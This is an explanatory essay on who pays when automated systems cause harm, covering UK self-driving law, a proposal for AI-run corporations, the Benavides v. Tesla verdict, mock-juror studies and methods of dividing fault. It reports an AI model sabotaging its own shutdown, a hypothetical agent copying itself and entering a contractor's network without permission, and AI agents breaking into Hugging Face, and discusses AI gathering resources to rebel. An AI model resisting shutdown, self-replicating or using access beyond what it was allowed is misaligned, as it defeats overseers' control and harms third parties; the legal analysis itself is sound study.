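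Insurers are better placed than victims to pursue manufacturers. Suppose it costs £200,000 to prove a flaw in a car's software. Nobody would spend that to recover a £15,000 repair bill. But an insurer that has paid 200 such bills for the same model has £3 million at stake, so the investigation is worthwhile. If it can't prove the flaw, it can still charge more to insure that model, and some buyers will choose a different car.

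The police have no case against the woman for how the car drove. The transport secretary can suspend the car's authorisation and, if the company broke a regulatory requirement, issue a "redress notice" in favour of road users who suffered loss or damage. According to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, even "inconvenience" or "annoyance" can be enough for a notice. The Act also makes it a crime for the company to give regulators false safety information. Like air accident investigators, official inspectors can investigate the accident to prevent similar ones, without assigning blame.

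Suppose instead that the car had noticed the roadworks and sounded an alarm asking the woman to take over, but she kept reading. Once the time allowed for the handover runs out, she is liable like any other driver. But she keeps her immunity if the accident happened because the car responded unsafely to her inaction, for example by stopping in the fast lane. If she produces some evidence of this, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. If she did take over, but the car had already steered towards the motorcyclist, she is protected as long as she then drove as a careful driver would.

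These distinctions depend on a few seconds of data. The woman must prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time, which she can hardly do without the car's records. HSF Kramer's *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018) noted that the 2018 Act did not address recording such data or who could see it. The government is now considering rules on data storage for insurance claims, along with a minimum time for handovers, according to Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles*. Without rules on data storage, the insurer would pay quickly but might never find out from whom to recover the money.

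### How much of the scheme is in force

The 2018 Act's insurance rules took effect in 2021, but the transport secretary can't authorise any car under the 2024 Act until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. Consultation on a draft ended on 9 September 2026. CMS expects the full scheme in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026).

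The draft described in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets the standard as a careful and competent human driver. Officials would test behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules, instead of relying on accident statistics. This makes a single crash much easier to judge. The department cites research by Waymo, an American robotaxi company, which found that its cars had 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles than human drivers. A car from a company with that record could still misread a row of cones, and the statistics alone would not show whether the company should be held responsible for the mistake.

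One part of the 2024 Act is already in operation. Since 15 May 2026, companies have been able to apply for permits to carry passengers in automated vehicles, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). In London, the government can issue a permit only with the consent of the city's transport authority. The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) found in October that no fully driverless passenger service had yet started anywhere in Europe.

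Uber and the British company Wayve launched a robotaxi service in London in early September, with a driver ready to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets as Europe weighs more self-driving vehicles* (2026). They licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, which must have a human driver, instead of using the new permits (Popa, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, 2026). This was still the case on 1 November, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026).

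These drivers have no immunity, and the rest of the 2024 Act won't give them any while they keep their present job, because a car isn't legally travelling autonomously if somebody is watching it in order to intervene. A person who doesn't have to watch the road will therefore have more protection than a driver employed to watch it. From January 2027 companies may not advertise a car to British users as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless the government has approved it as self-driving. That should make drivers less likely to misunderstand which kind of car they are in and wrongly believe they have immunity.

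### Finding out which AI acted

After a crash, the car is usually still there and has a number plate, but AI agents have no equivalent, and many exist for only a few seconds. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) illustrate the problem in *How to Count AIs* with a story set in 2030. A man lets a Claude agent speed up his home internet. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model, and enlists small open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI arrives because his home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the version of Claude recorded in the logs.

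Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification that the law would need. The first, *thin identity*, ties each action to a human principal, the person or company for whom the agent acted, much as banks check who their customers are. People will often try to evade such checks, because they risk being sued for what their agents do and because copying an agent is far easier than stealing a passport.

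*Thick identity* means telling the agents themselves apart by their goals. Arbel and colleagues want this because a principal can take every reasonable precaution and still not foresee what an agent will do. They compare such an agent to a Walmart employee who goes on a killing spree. It would be absurd if the law could punish only Walmart, since the employee knew his own plans and could easily have prevented the deaths.

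A penalty works only if it falls on the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a legal system that always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care about her sister, punishing Anna won't change what Betty does. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to protect Betty, and only punishing both will deter them.

It isn't obvious whether two copies of an AI are more like the first pair of twins or the second. In experiments by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when researchers told them that no other copy existed. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models treat a copy's survival as partly their own.

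### A company with human owners and AI managers

Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. Like any company, it could own property, make contracts and be sued. Its human owners would have to disclose their ownership, but AI agents would run it. The managing agent would hold a secret digital key, and every official act would carry a certificate made with that key. The manager could also issue limited certificates to other agents. One certificate might let an agent inspect network settings but not change them, while another might let an agent spend up to $100. Banks and suppliers would check each certificate against a public register in a fraction of a second.

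This provides thin identity, because investigators can trace a signed act to the company and then to its owners. The company couldn't escape responsibility by arguing that an agent had exceeded its authority, because the law wouldn't recognise the agents inside the company as separate actors.

Thick identity would emerge from the company's property. An agent needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal. If one agent in the company causes harm, the company pays damages, and its managing agent has less to work with. The manager would therefore give wide powers only to agents that share its goals. In one example, a Claude agent told to book a flight to Istanbul must decide how far to trust a copy told to book one to Copenhagen. It might let the copy book only the car to the airport. Companies that misjudged which agents to trust would waste their assets and close. The surviving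 companies would be those that behaved as if they had one coherent set of goals.

The thin half of the proposal is much more convincing, but it leaves a gap when agents act without certificates. Certificates work for contracts and payments because the other side can refuse to deal without one. But Hugging Face had no chance to ask OpenAI's agents for a certificate in the July break-in, and an agent that breaks into a computer has no reason to sign its work. Under the proposal, an act without a certificate is not the company's act. Arbel and colleagues would eventually make registration compulsory for agents that deal with the public, and penalise businesses that fail to check. The victim of an unsigned act would still have to look for other evidence. A better rule would make the company liable for whatever its agents do on computing power it has paid for, whether or not they sign.

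An A-corp may also be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Arbel and colleagues would normally limit the owners' liability to what they have invested, partly to encourage people to use A-corps. Victims could therefore collect little from an A-corp with few assets, and it would have little reason to buy safeguards. Courts can sometimes make owners pay personally if they gave a company far too little money, but a victim would first have to sue for this. Owners can also take the profits out before anyone sues. Compulsory insurance, as for cars, would solve more of the problem.

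The thick half assumes that agents will protect their company's assets. An agent managing a warehouse for years might do so, but one with a task due in a few days loses little if the company goes bankrupt afterwards. Competition wouldn't necessarily favour lawful companies either, because a company that harms strangers without being caught keeps its money and grows.

### Objections, and Argentina's bill

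One objection to Arbel and colleagues' proposal is that it treats software as human. Fines work on people partly because people feel fear and disappointment, which AI agents may not. Arbel and colleagues reply that an agent only has to adjust its behaviour when a course of action becomes less favourable, and that current agents already do this when a tool is slow or unavailable. This is a fair reply in principle, but much of the proposal depends on agents weighing up a lawsuit that might come in two years, which is very different from choosing a faster tool.

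Another worry is that an AI system might behave well only until it had enough resources to misbehave. An A-corp would give it a legal way to gather them. Arbel and colleagues respond that courts could at least see and confiscate those resources, that a system with a lawful way to pursue its goals has less to gain from rebellion, and that other A-corps would help defend an arrangement they profited from. But confiscation works only if the authorities act before the system has moved its assets or no longer needs them. The argument about other A-corps is even weaker if most of them run on copies of the same model.

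Critics also fear that such companies would gradually take over the economy. Arbel and colleagues answer that the profits from automation will go somewhere in any case, perhaps to a few AI developers, and that governments could tax A-corps and vote to keep them out of critical sectors. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki had earlier argued for banning companies run by algorithms because they would mostly be useful to criminals. A register of owners partly addresses that objection, but only in countries that require one.

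Argentina may test a version without a named responsible person. On 29 May 2026 President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to create "automated companies" run entirely by AI agents. Such a company would have to declare its automation in its charter, include the word "Automatizada" in its name, and use its own assets to pay for harm its agents cause. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on CLS Blue Sky Blog, Arbel and colleagues support the rule on assets but object that the bill has no register, no digital keys and no duty to disclose the owners, so a victim may be unable to find the company that owes the money. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that legal personhood would give AI a master key to financial and political systems. Arbel and colleagues reply that registration and certificates that the state can revoke would instead make legal personhood a way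 to restrain AI agents.

The missing owners also make it harder for victims to get compensation. If an automated company has lost or spent its assets, a victim in Argentina would have nobody else to pursue unless he could find out which human set it up or profited from it.

### Naming people inside an AI company

A company's name is on the door, but after an accident it can be hard to find out who inside it made the decision. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, addresses this for developers of the most capable models. Companies that sign the code's chapter on safety agree to allocate four kinds of responsibility for severe risks:

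| Role | What it involves | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risks | A committee of the board |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | The heads of research or product |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the risk owners and checking their work | A chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the whole process is adequate | The head of internal audit |

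The chief risk officer should not also run the business activities that create the risk. This is sensible because a head of research who wants to release a model is badly placed to judge the case for delay. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

Holding one of these roles doesn't make anyone personally liable to victims, and the code is voluntary. But it can make a later inquiry easier. When OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, three days before its agents broke into Hugging Face, somebody approved that decision or failed to prevent it. If a company has recorded who owned the risk, investigators can start with that person's messages instead of reconstructing the chain of command. Knowing this, the risk owner may also ask harder questions before restarting a test.

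### When the named person is only the nearest one

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has described how naming a person can go wrong. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

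One of her examples is the accident at Three Mile Island. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed it was shut and made the accident worse, and they received much of the early blame. Another example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, then stalled the aircraft.

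A fatal accident in Arizona in 2018 is closer to the case of the London robotaxis. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer drove, and had reduced the crew from two people to one. The remaining employee, Rafaela Vasquez, was watching a show on her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

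Vasquez was careless, and could probably have stopped the car if she had been looking. But people are bad at watching a machine that almost never requires intervention, and Uber had chosen to rely on one person doing it for hours. Punishing her gave Uber little reason to improve the software or bring back the second crew member. Courts sometimes hold the company responsible as well as the driver. In 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla partly to blame for a fatal crash involving Autopilot.

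The British immunity for users-in-charge directly addresses Elish's concern. The immunity would fail if cars could hand over control a second before impact, so the transport secretary must require cars to give alarms that users can notice, allow enough time to respond, and cope safely if nobody does. Limited liability similarly protects the man in the story about home internet. He only tapped "yes", and a large personal penalty would have done little to teach him how to supervise a swarm of agents. But limited liability would leave the contractor uncompensated if the A-corp had no money, which is another reason to require insurance.

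### What the named person must be able to do

Naming a responsible person makes a system safer only if that person knows how the system is behaving, has the authority to stop it, and can get it repaired. They also need enough money or insurance to pay for the harm. If any of these is missing, the law mostly transfers a loss or a punishment rather than making the system safer. The British self-driving company should have all of them once the regulations are complete, since it must be competent and financially sound and can lose its authorisation. The driver of a London robotaxi can stop the car, but can't repair its software or pay for a serious injury.

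The clinic's chatbot offers several candidates:

| Whom the law might name | What they could do to prevent the death | Could they pay $10 million? |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse who handles complaints about the chatbot | Report a warning sign | No |
| The clinic's medical director | Delete the line "always give a specific dose", or switch the chatbot off | No |
| The clinic | The same, or buy the $40,000 filter | Only with insurance |
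| The fine-tuning firm | Check the leaflets for $5,000 | Only with insurance |
| The developer of the general-purpose model | Refuse to supply firms that skip the check | Yes |

Naming the medical director would work badly, though it would look like firm accountability. If she had $500,000, the filter would save her only $5,000 a year in expected liability. A fully insured clinic would save about $100,000 a year in premiums if the insurer could tell that the filter worked. The director would probably demand higher pay for the risk or refuse the role.

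The law could follow the British model and name the clinic as the party that pays the family, because the family already knows which clinic it is. It could require the clinic to carry $10 million of insurance and let the insurer recover the money from the fine-tuning firm, which would give that firm a reason to check its leaflets. The law would also have to ban contracts that waive such claims, and the fine-tuning firm would need its own insurance.

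The director could still have a personal duty that matched her powers. She would have to read the complaints, and she could switch the chatbot off without asking the finance department. She would answer to her professional regulator if she ignored a warning about doses. She wouldn't answer for leaflets she had never seen.

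## Dividing fault by percentage among developers, deployers and users

A law that names the clinic as the payer in advance lets the family collect before anyone works out how much the clinic contributed to the death. In American courts, a jury often has to decide that first, by hearing what each party did and assigning each a percentage of the fault. The judge then converts the percentages into money. This method, called apportionment, aims at causal accuracy more directly than a named payer or a list of injuries does.

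### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Claims Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and seriously injured him.

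Her family and Angulo sued Tesla. They argued that its warnings were inadequate and that Autopilot should have refused to work on that road, used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and braked for objects outside the car's lane. The jury reached its decision on 1 August 2025 (Hanson Bridgett, *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*, 2025), putting 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla.

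The jurors valued the losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was $42.57 million. McGee's $86.43 million share only reduced the amount Tesla owed for those losses. CarComplaints' *Benavides v. Tesla* reports that he had already settled and was not a defendant. In Florida, a company generally owes only its own percentage of the damages, even if the rest of the fault is assigned to someone who isn't a defendant.

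The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, so the division of fault determined less than a fifth of the $243 million Tesla was ordered to pay. Before the trial, Tesla refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). If the jury had awarded only compensation, Tesla would have paid $17 million less than that offer.

Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supports Tesla in the appeal, points out that the plaintiffs tried the case only on strict liability. The jurors therefore had to compare the driver's carelessness with the car's defect, even though the two have no common unit of measurement.

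Tesla (2025) asked the trial judge to set the verdict aside, arguing that McGee alone had caused the crash. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he admitted that he wouldn't have crashed if he had been paying attention. These facts make his carelessness a but-for cause of the crash, but a crash can have several. Jurors could also believe that he would have watched the road if Autopilot had refused to work there. Tesla's better argument is that the plaintiffs' experts were guessing how a reckless man would have behaved in a different car. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026.

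Tesla's appeal is pending in the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). One dispute is whether Tesla's 33 percent share of fault lowers the cap on punitive damages, which Florida sets at three times compensatory damages. Bloom used the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which makes the cap $387 million. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that only Tesla's share of that amount counts, so the cap is $127.71 million and the punitive award must fall by $72 million. It cites a 2023 case in which Florida's Supreme Court used the reduced figure for a tobacco company that was half responsible.

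The Chamber's reading would prevent some odd results. Under Bloom's reading, a company with 1 percent of the fault for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could owe $3 million in punitive damages. Bloom's reading also has some merit, because if Tesla's design was a but-for cause, it was a cause of the whole death, not a third of it. On the Chamber's reading, each percentage point of fault would add about $5.2 million to Tesla's maximum liability, with $1.29 million in compensation and $3.87 million in the cap on punitive damages.

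Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama's and Georgia's, has asked the court to overturn the verdict or apply the lower cap, according to Electrek. A Florida bill to limit the liability of makers of such driving systems died in committee in March 2026.

### Colorado's rule for discrimination cases

In 2026 Colorado replaced its AI Act with a law that divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. As Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, it applies to claims under the state's anti-discrimination law about consequential decisions that an automated system materially influenced.

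Suppose a lender rejects an applicant because a credit model underrates people from her neighbourhood. The developer trained the model on biased records, and the lender ignored a complaint about it. A jury might assign 60 percent of the fault to the developer and 40 percent to the lender. Proving the lender careless only reduces the developer's share, whereas under a rule like Rhode Island's H 8052 it would release the developer from liability. The developer therefore has less to gain from proving it.

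Fault is easier to divide for discrimination by a model than for many other harms. Experts can run the same thousand applications through a credit model, first with the developer's data corrected and then with the lender's settings corrected, and count the rejections each time. They have no such sample when a death follows a single conversation.

### Mock jurors who blamed the AI

Jurors usually have no such count and must rely on their own judgement. Nguyen and colleagues tested how people do this when an AI system seems partly at fault. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each of them two of four invented scenarios. In one, criminals faked a kidnapping by cloning the voice of the victim's wife from her TikTok videos. In another, an AI system deleted a business's files after the victim had ignored two emails recommending backups. The other two involved a harmful weight-loss plan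 and a leaked manuscript.

Participants first learned the legal tests for carelessness, but-for causation and foreseeability. The experiment then had three phases:

1. Participants divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI system itself.
2. The researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and they divided it again among the other three.
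3. They learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and divided the fault once more while a calculator on the screen showed the effect.

In the first phase, 36 percent of participants assigned the AI some of the fault in at least one of their two cases, and about a quarter of individual answers did so. Participants blamed the AI most often in the cases of the leaked manuscript and the deleted files, which the researchers had written so that the company played a causal role. One participant assigned the AI 65 percent of the fault for deleting the files and thought the company deserved no separate blame because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Seeing everyday chatbots as capable of planning or feeling was at most weakly associated with blaming the AI.

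The second phase showed where that blame went. Three participants had given identical first answers about the manuscript:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Nguyen and colleagues call blame that moves from the AI to the victim or user "leakage", and they measure it in two ways. Under the absolute measure, the company should take over all of the AI's 15 percent, as juror A decided. By that standard, blame leaked in the answers of jurors B and C, and in 73 percent of the answers that had blamed the AI.

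Under the proportional measure, everyone's share can grow at the same rate without counting as leakage. The company had 40 of the 85 points that didn't belong to the AI, so its proportional share is 47 percent. The victim's is 12 percent and the user's is 41 percent. Juror B's answer matches these figures, so it contains no proportional leakage. Juror C's answer does contain leakage, because it gives both the victim and the user more than their proportional shares. By this measure, 27 percent of the answers contained leakage. Both counts ignore very small changes.

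The choice between the two measures depends on what the AI resembles. If it is like an employee, that supports the absolute measure, because an employer answers for an employee's whole share. American courts and statutes usually spread the share of a bankrupt or immune party in proportion to fault, so likening the AI to such a party supports the other measure. The 27 percent is the better evidence of bias, since juror B hadn't changed the balance of blame among the three. But that figure may be too high. Every participant heard that the AI couldn't bear fault, so there was no comparison group to show how many people change their answers when simply asked twice.

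On a loss of $100,000, juror C's first answer would have reduced the victim's compensation by $10,000 for the victim's own fault, and the second by $25,000. California's ban on the autonomy defence doesn't prevent this, because it binds only defendants. Judges could tell jurors to count whatever the AI did as the deploying company's conduct. This instruction would add almost no expense, but it would need testing, and it would be fair only where the law makes the company answer for the AI.

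### How autonomy changes the blame

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied how much the AI decided for itself. British and American participants read about an AI system that hacked into bank accounts. In the first version the user told it to make money by hacking. In the second, the user asked only for money and the AI chose the method. In the third, the AI began to seek power and chose both the goal and the method. About 160 people each read one version and rated the user and the AI separately, from 0 to 100:

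| Who decided what | Causal rating: user | Causal rating: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the method | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI the method | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

Nearly all the change comes between the first version and the second. The AI's causal rating did not differ significantly between the version where it chose only the method and the version where it also chose the goal. In the third version, people still rated the user's blame at about 50, although the user had asked for nothing harmful.

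Another experiment swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. Participants consistently rated the human as more of a cause than an AI that had done the same thing. When the story included the AI's developer, they also rated the developer as a major cause. Including the developer lowered their ratings of the user but not of the AI.

These ratings aren't shares of fault, because they don't have to add up to 100, and the participants weren't applying legal tests. But the result about the developer matters for trials, because if the developer has settled or is beyond the court's reach, and jurors hear little about it, they may put more of the fault on the user. An ordinary person who asked an agent to earn some money could then be blamed for harm they had little control over, a position Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

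### When one of the parties can't pay

A percentage is worth only what its owner can pay. Suppose a jury values the patient's death at $10 million and gives the fine-tuning firm 50 percent of the fault, the clinic 40 percent and the patient 10 percent. The firm has only $1 million, while the clinic has insurance. American states would handle the missing $4 million in different ways:

| Rule | Firm pays | Clinic pays | Family receives |
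|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays only its own share | $1m | $4m | $5m |
| The others absorb the unpaid part in proportion to their fault | $1m | $7.2m | $8.2m |
| Joint and several liability | $1m | $8m | $9m |

Under joint and several liability, the family could collect the whole $9 million from the clinic, which would then have to pursue the firm. This gives clinics a good reason to ask suppliers for proof of insurance before signing a contract. But a rich company with very little fault can have to pay for nearly everything. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a victim who is 1 percent at fault for a $100,000 injury can collect $99,000 from a defendant who is also 1 percent at fault.

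Many states therefore compromise by setting a threshold. In Pennsylvania a defendant owes the full amount only if it has at least 60 percent of the fault. In *Spencer v. Johnson* a jury gave an employee 19 percent and the employer 45 percent. The court added the two shares because employers are liable for their employees' fault, and the total of 64 percent put the employer over the threshold. If courts treated AI systems like employees, a share that jurors wanted to give the AI could be added to the deploying company's share and put the company over the threshold.

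Thresholds apply to victims too. In a few states a victim with any fault gets nothing, and in many others a victim gets nothing once their share of fault reaches 50 or 51 percent. A single percentage point can therefore decide whether the victim gets anything, so jurors who know the rule might adjust their findings to get the result they want. The third phase of the mock-juror experiment tested this by teaching two-thirds of participants a rule with such a threshold and the rest only rules without one.

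Only 10 of the 258 answers from people who knew about a threshold crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 in the other group. None of the four rules had a clear effect by itself, but together they raised the share of answers on the side of the threshold that favoured the victim by 3.9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

The participants who did cross a threshold didn't mention the money. One cut a victim's fault from 50 to 49 percent, just enough to save the award, and called it "a small adjustment". Another raised the company's fault from 10 to 51 percent, exactly the level at which it would owe everything, and explained this by assuming the company had promised to keep the manuscript safe, which the story didn't say.

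Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could safely apply joint and several liability to companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. Nevada and Oregon usually make each defendant pay only its own share, but they already keep joint and several liability for some kinds of pollution. This rule would help victims when jurors shift the AI's blame to a user with no money, but not when they shift it to the victim alone, as happened in 24 percent of the answers that had blamed the AI.

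The evidence that jurors won't invent fault is too weak to support the proposal. Participants decided alone, and the researchers didn't tell them who could pay. Jurors who suspect that the user is penniless and the company is rich have a much stronger reason than those participants had to find the company slightly at fault.

### Calculating shares with Shapley values

Jurors seem to be better at ranking parties by fault than at deciding how much fault each one bears. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants whether each party had helped to cause the harm, had a duty to prevent it, and could have prevented it. When the answers were worse for one party than for another, participants gave that party at least as much fault in 84 percent of comparisons, against 58 percent if the shares had been shuffled at random. But when the answers were the same for two parties, their shares were within ten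 percentage points of each other in only 37 percent of comparisons, against 27 percent by chance. In *Benavides*, ten points were worth $12.9 million in compensation alone. Real juries deliberate, which may remove some of this inconsistency.

A formula would at least treat equal contributions equally. The best known is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. It imagines that the parties' mistakes happen one after another, and asks how much harm each mistake adds to those before it. A party's share is the average of that amount over every possible order:

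Share of party *i* = average of [v(S with *i*) − v(S)]

S is the group of parties whose mistakes came earlier, and v(S) is the harm that those mistakes would have caused without the others.

In the original clinic case, the wrong leaflets and the line "always give a specific dose" together caused the patient's death, and neither would have been enough alone. If the two mistakes are added one at a time, the first adds nothing and the second adds the whole $10 million. Each mistake comes second in one of the two possible orders, so the fine-tuning firm and the clinic owe $5 million each.

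In the other version, the clinic had also typed the wrong schedule into its system prompt, and either firm's mistake alone would have been enough to cause the harm. Whichever mistake is counted first adds $10 million and the second adds nothing, so each firm's average is again $5 million.

In the first case, the firm would have saved the patient by running the $5,000 check, but in the second, the clinic would also have had to correct its typing error. The but-for test at least gives different answers in the two cases, while the NESS test and the Shapley value do not. Other companies could not tell from a "50/50" judgment whether one precaution is enough or they need two.

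The split can also weaken incentives. Suppose a precaution costs the firm $60,000 a year and prevents $100,000 of expected harm. If the firm pays for only half the harm, the precaution saves it $50,000, so the firm won't take it. The clinic would save the other $50,000, so the two could agree to share the cost, but only if they see the problem before the accident.

Shapley values are more informative when the parties' positions differ. Suppose the leaflets are dangerous when combined with either the clinic's line or the developer's failure to add a warning about doses. These three factors can be added in six orders. The leaflets complete the fatal combination in four of them, and the clinic's line and the developer's failure in one each. The fine-tuning firm therefore owes two-thirds and the others a sixth each. This makes sense because correcting the leaflets was the only single change that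 would have prevented the death.

The formula divides the loss by contribution, so a court must first decide whose conduct was wrongful and therefore who belongs in the calculation. The patient's question was as necessary to the harm as the leaflets, and if the original calculation included it, the patient would bear a third of the loss for asking something sensible. The court must also work out what would have happened under every combination of mistakes. There are 1,024 combinations with ten parties and more than a million with twenty.

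### Comparing each part with its specification

In *Causal Liability in Autonomous Systems*, Aryan, Chockler and Mousavi propose a calculation that takes less computation and that manufacturers could write into contracts with their suppliers. Each part has a specification of what it should do. After a failure, engineers replace faulty parts with correct ones in a simulation and look for the smallest sets of replacements that would have prevented the failure. Suppliers whose parts appear in none of these sets owe nothing, and the others pay according to how much correcting their parts helps.

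One example is an automatic braking system with a speedometer, a radar, a braking coefficient and a control unit, all slightly wrong. The brakes fail if the force reaches 250 units, and it reaches 420. Correcting the speedometer or the radar alone still leaves it at 380. Correcting the coefficient alone changes nothing. But correcting any two of these three makes the car safe.

To find the speedometer's share, the engineers ask how much correcting it helps once another part has been corrected. If the radar has been corrected, correcting the speedometer removes the remaining 130 units. If the coefficient has been corrected, it removes 170, so the speedometer's average is 150. The radar's average is also 150 and the coefficient's is 130, for a total of 430. The speedometer and the radar are therefore each responsible for 35 percent and the coefficient for 30 percent. The control unit was also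 faulty, but its supplier pays nothing because correcting it wouldn't have helped prevent the failure.

The method takes less work because it limits how many parts the engineers replace at once. The researchers compared it with Shapley values on random systems of 5 to 14 parts. With up to three replacements at a time, the two usually gave the same answer and differed substantially in at most about 7 percent of cases. The new method was also much faster on large systems.

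It would also divide fault equally in both versions of the clinic case, but its first step produces the information that the percentages lack. In the original case, that step finds two sets of one correction each, since correcting either the leaflets or the clinic's line is enough. In the version with the typing error, it finds one set of two corrections, since both are needed. A court that published these sets along with the shares would tell other companies what they need to fix.

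The larger difficulty is specifying what each part should do. A radar should report the true distance, but no document states how a chatbot should answer every question. Companies could specify narrow points, for instance that a medical model must never recommend a dose that contradicts the official schedule. Suppliers would then have a reason to bargain for vague specifications, because a supplier whose part meets its specification owes nothing. If the specification is dangerous, every part may meet it, and then nobody is held responsible under this method. Aryan and colleagues leave such design flaws to future work.

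### Hilbert's layers of intention

Hilbert would divide responsibility by looking at what people intended when they built and used the system. He distinguishes five layers of human choices, which could apply to the clinic's chatbot like this:

| Layer | In the clinic case |
|---|---|
| The objective the system learns to pursue | The developer's choice of what to reward in training |
| Training and alignment | The fine-tuning firm's leaflets |
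| Deployment | The clinic's line "always give a specific dose" |
| Use | The patient's question |
| Care after deployment | Any failure to act on earlier complaints |

For each party, a court would ask whether the choice was the party's own, whether that choice caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and what share of the responsibility should follow. A party's share grows with how specific its intention was and how much it knew or should have known. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The developer chose the odds of each result but not the result, so it is responsible mainly for whether those odds were acceptable and whether it warned people about them.

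This gives jurors a sensible order in which to examine the evidence, but it doesn't settle the percentages. The clinic specifically wanted the chatbot to name a dose every time, whereas the fine-tuning firm never noticed that the schedule was wrong. The clinic deserves the larger share if jurors go by intention, but the firm may deserve it if they go by what each should have known, because it could have found the mistake for $5,000. Two careful jurors could accept the whole scheme and still disagree about whether the split should be 70/30 or 30/70.

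Hilbert admits four gaps. First, it is hard to prove how much each company in a supply chain contributed to the harm. Second, victims can't see inside the model to show what went wrong, so he suggests a presumption of defect like the European one. Third, product liability traditionally focuses on the moment of sale, but AI systems change and reveal new problems afterwards, so he suggests clearer duties to monitor them after release. Fourth, lawsuits take years while a chatbot handles millions of conversations a week, so he suggests a specialised public agency.

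For the first gap he points to American law on toxic waste sites, under which a polluter can generally be liable for the whole cost of the clean-up unless it proves how the harm can be divided. In the clinic case, this rule would let the family collect full compensation from either the fine-tuning firm or the clinic. A defendant that wanted to pay less would have to produce the evidence itself, and would do so only if it expected to save more than the evidence cost.

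## Tracing a model's behaviour to its training data

Under the toxic-waste rule that Hilbert suggests, the fine-tuning firm might try to pay less by saying that it bought the incorrect leaflets from a publisher, or that the general-purpose model had already picked up the mistake from the web. To prove either, it must show how particular documents affected the model. Researchers call the methods for estimating this *training data attribution*. A firm can already use them to find bad examples in its own data, but they are much less useful for proving that one supplier's documents caused a particular answer.

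### Removing one document at a time

The most direct experiment is leave-one-out retraining. An engineer retrains the model on everything except one document, asks the same question and sees whether the answer changes. This is a but-for test, but running it for every document costs far too much. If a fine-tuning run costs $500 and the firm used 6,000 leaflets, testing every leaflet would cost $3 million. For the largest general-purpose models, a single run can cost more than $100 million, and there are billions of documents to test. One run per document also wouldn't be enough, because training is partly random and two runs on identical data produce slightly different models.

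An influence function replaces the retraining with a calculation. The method comes from statistics, where Frank Hampel described it in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to neural networks in 2017. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, give the formula for removing one training example, z:

f(θ<sub>−z</sub>) − f(θ) ≈ (1/n) × ∇f(θ)<sup>T</sup> × H<sup>−1</sup> × ∇ℓ(z, θ)

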